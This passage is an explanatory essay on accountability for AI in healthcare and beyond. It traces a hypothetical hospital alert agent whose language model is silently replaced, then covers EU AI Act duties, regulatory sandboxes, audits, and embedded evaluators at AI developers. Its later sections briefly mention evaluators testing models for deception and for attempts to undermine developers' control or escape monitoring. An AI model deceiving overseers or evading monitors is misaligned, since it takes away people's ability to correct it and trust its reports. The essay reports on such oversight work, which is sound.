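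A gap in one layer creates work in another. For instance, when better software leaves an operator out of practice, either management has to set a policy of regular drills or a regulator has to require them.

Gaps in regulation also shift responsibility down to manufacturers, operators and their staff. When no suitable standard exists, Burton and McDermid see three choices for a regulator: restrict the system until existing standards fit, accept an argument that the system is equally safe, or prohibit it. The second choice leaves the manufacturer to justify what "safe enough" means. If that justification is weak, the hospital has to compensate with closer monitoring, and if the hospital has no analyst available, the night nurse becomes the main safeguard.

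The framework is a proposal, and Burton and McDermid knew of no public data showing that car makers used such feedback. They limit it to AI that performs specific tasks in a well-defined context, which excludes many agents. They leave open how to divide responsibility between manufacturers, operators and regulators.

### One update, four organisations

Suppose the hospital is in an EU country and has replaced the original warning model with an agent. The supplier, here called the product maker, built the agent on a language model from another company, the model developer. The language model summarises nurses' notes, and the agent uses the summaries when deciding whether to send an alert.

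One night the developer replaces the language model but keeps its name. The new version writes shorter summaries and tends to leave out remarks such as "daughter says she isn't herself". The product maker runs its usual test on 500 past patients who deteriorated. The agent flagged 420 of them with the old version and flags 414 with the new one, a difference that looks like chance. But among the 25 patients who had normal readings and a worried remark in their notes, the number flagged fell from 20 to 14.

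| Organisation | What it knows | What it can change | What it has to tell others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | It replaced the model, and how it trained the new one | The model, and how long the old version stays available | Whatever its written agreement with the product maker requires |
| Product maker | Its test results and which hospitals use the agent | The agent's instructions, its tests and its choice of model | Instructions and known limits to hospitals, and serious incidents to the regulator |
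| Hospital | Its patients, its staffing and how nurses respond | The alert threshold within agreed limits, and whether to use the agent | Serious incidents to the product maker and the authorities, under the AI Act |
| Regulator | The original application, and reports from many hospitals | Whether and on what conditions the product stays on sale | Corrective action to other national authorities |

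Nobody in this chain has done anything obviously wrong. The developer doesn't know that a daughter's remark matters to an alert, and the nurses who would know that don't know the model has changed. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh describe this problem in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), using the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what one organisation can see along its chain. The hospital can see the product maker but may not be able to see the developer.

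The EU AI Act gives most duties to the "provider", which here is the product maker. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that this is meant to let the provider meet its own obligations. The hospital isn't a party to the agreement, so it learns only what the product maker tells it about the language model. The CERRE paper also finds that real supply chains are often more complex and change faster than the Act's fixed roles allow.

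According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, an organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system into one by changing its purpose. A hospital that used a general chatbot to decide which patients needed urgent review could therefore acquire a provider's duties. The original provider normally has to cooperate with the new one, but the Act makes an exception if the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A developer can do this in its standard terms, and the hospital would then lack the information it needs to fulfil its new duties.

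These duties don't yet protect the hospital. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date when the duties will apply to AI in medical devices and other regulated products. Until then, the hospital has to rely on device law and its contracts.

A useful contract would require notice of any change to the underlying language model, even when the product's version number stays the same. It would also require separate test results for groups such as quiet patients with worried relatives. The notice has to be long enough for both the product maker and the hospital to test the new model. If the developer gives 30 days' notice, the product maker tests for 20 days and the hospital then takes 28 for its own comparison, the hospital finishes 18 days after the old model is withdrawn. The developer would have to keep the old model available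 for those 18 days. It probably won't do that for one hospital, but it might for a product maker with 200 hospital customers.

### Regulation that learns

Regulators that fix their rules before seeing how companies respond can make the same mistake as engineers who test a product only once. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that laws sorting AI systems into risk categories treat risk as a property of a product, while much of the harm comes from interactions between products, companies, users and the rules themselves. Companies adapt to a rule, so it may move harm to a place where nobody is measuring it.

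For example, raising the hospital's alert threshold reduces false alarms but leaves more deteriorating patients without an alert, so a regulator that limited only false alarms would judge the change a success. A supplier could also remove the alert, sell the same score as a "staffing dashboard" and argue that it no longer sold a medical device.

Paz wants regulators to treat each rule as an intervention whose effects they must study. They would map who makes which decisions, simulate how companies might respond, and revise the rule when its results differ from what they expected. He thinks better risk models can't fix the present approach. That claim is too strong, because a regulator that also counted missed patients would have detected the harm in the threshold example. His paper is a policy argument and doesn't measure how often rules displace harm.

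A regulatory sandbox puts some of this learning into practice. A company tests a new system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, usually before putting it on general sale. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids administrative fines but must still compensate people it harms. Each EU country must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned. A sandbox could let the regulator watch the product maker test a new language model on old notes, though it would reveal less about how nurses behave after a year of use.

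Critics of adaptive regulation object that companies and hospitals can't plan if the rules keep changing, and that a judge may struggle to decide which version applied on the day of an accident. EU lawmakers recently chose certainty over flexibility when deciding when high-risk duties should start. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Commission had proposed linking the start to readiness, but the final law has fixed dates.

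Supporters can reply that regulators can fix the procedure for revising a rule, such as one review a year and a separate route for emergencies. Burton and McDermid suggest specifications that standards bodies can publish faster than full standards, and requalifying systems at regular intervals. These measures reduce the uncertainty but add work. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE already complains in *AI omnibus* (2026) that medical device makers face overlapping duties under two EU laws. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the Commission may now limit the AI Act's application where device law has similar requirements. This could remove some of the duplication.

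Another objection is capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. A regulator that learns from experience needs data and expertise, and companies have most of both. They can offer the studies that suit them and hire the regulator's best staff. Large companies may even welcome demanding rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against letting companies use safety concerns in this way. Regulators can reduce their dependence on companies by collecting data directly from hospitals and publishing their reasons for each change, though they need a budget for this. Fixed rules don't prevent capture either, because companies can lobby while legislators write them.

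Evidence that adaptive regulation reduces harm is the weakest part of the case for it. In *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025), Paz borrows methods from research on why engineering students drop out, and concedes that comparable evidence is largely absent from AI governance. Regulatory sandboxes have a longer history in finance. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020) that firms that joined the British sandbox then raised about 15 per cent more capital than comparable firms outside it. This suggests that investors valued the supervision, but it doesn't show that customers were safer.

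Supporters can fairly say that fixed AI rules also lack a record of success, and that a regulator could introduce a rule in some regions first and compare the results. Such a comparison would answer the objection only if the regulator decided beforehand how to measure harm and was willing to withdraw a rule that failed.

### How outsiders get evidence

Incident reports reach a regulator only after somebody has noticed harm and linked it to a product. EU device makers must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. A fatal overdose would probably lead to a report, but an alert the agent failed to send might not, because patients on these wards sometimes deteriorate anyway. The regulator could find such harm by collecting counts of late rescues from every hospital that uses the agent, including hospitals that don't suspect a problem.

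Independent auditors can look for problems before anyone reports harm. So far, most AI developers have decided for themselves whether to allow audits. A legal requirement removes that choice, as in Illinois's SB 315, which requires audits from 2028. The value of such a requirement still depends on who selects the auditor and which records the auditor may see.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells such evaluations, but its argument fits the attack, since one of the models involved was unreleased. The outside researchers who investigated the attack had six days on site in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"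 doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". The arrangements that OpenAI announced on 16 November with four organisations are narrower:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control.
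- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has a preliminary agreement to test its monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish some findings.

Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher who says none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that there are no standards yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

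The terms for publication matter as much as access. If an employee told Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers would know that something was missing, though perhaps not how serious it was.

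Anthropic has gone further on access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic lets evaluators it has worked with before control what they publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones.

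Money can also weaken evaluators' independence. Anthropic pays for the work of its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, and the two companies run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter from evaluators who object to evaluators doing other business with the companies they assess. Nonprofits can avoid this conflict if they raise their own funds, though they still need the company's permission to enter. METR, for example, reported about $71 million in new commitments in August.

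The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies in less detail. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and a board committee to review the audits. The text is one page long and has no enforcement mechanism. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the first deadlines, which the White House announced after a meeting on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired on time may therefore start work before the company has settled the standards for its controls.

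| Route | What outsiders can see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Harm that somebody noticed and linked to the system | A report and follow-up, where the law requires them |
| Audits required by law | The records that the law opens to the auditor | The audit itself |
| Embedded evaluators | The models, records and staff that the company agrees to show | Nothing, though some may publish a refusal |
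| White House accord | What companies and their auditors choose to publish | Nothing |
| Government investigations and lawsuits | Documents and testimony relevant to the case | Documents and testimony, often only after harm |

The last row has become more important in the United States. The FTC is investigating several AI companies and, according to Baker Botts, will probably demand documents and testimony from executives. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could also force the company to disclose evidence. Investigators and courts have powers that an embedded evaluator lacks, but they work slowly and focus on possible breaches of the law, so they are unlikely to tell a hospital whether next month's model is suitable.

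Evaluators embedded at the model developer are looking for deception and attempts to escape control. They have no reason to check whether a summary leaves out a daughter's remark, so they may not report that failure either. The hospital's nurses and doctors can recognise it, but somebody has to send their examples back up the supply chain. The product maker could collect these examples from all its customers, remove the patients' details, and require the developer to test every new version on them before the old one is withdrawn.
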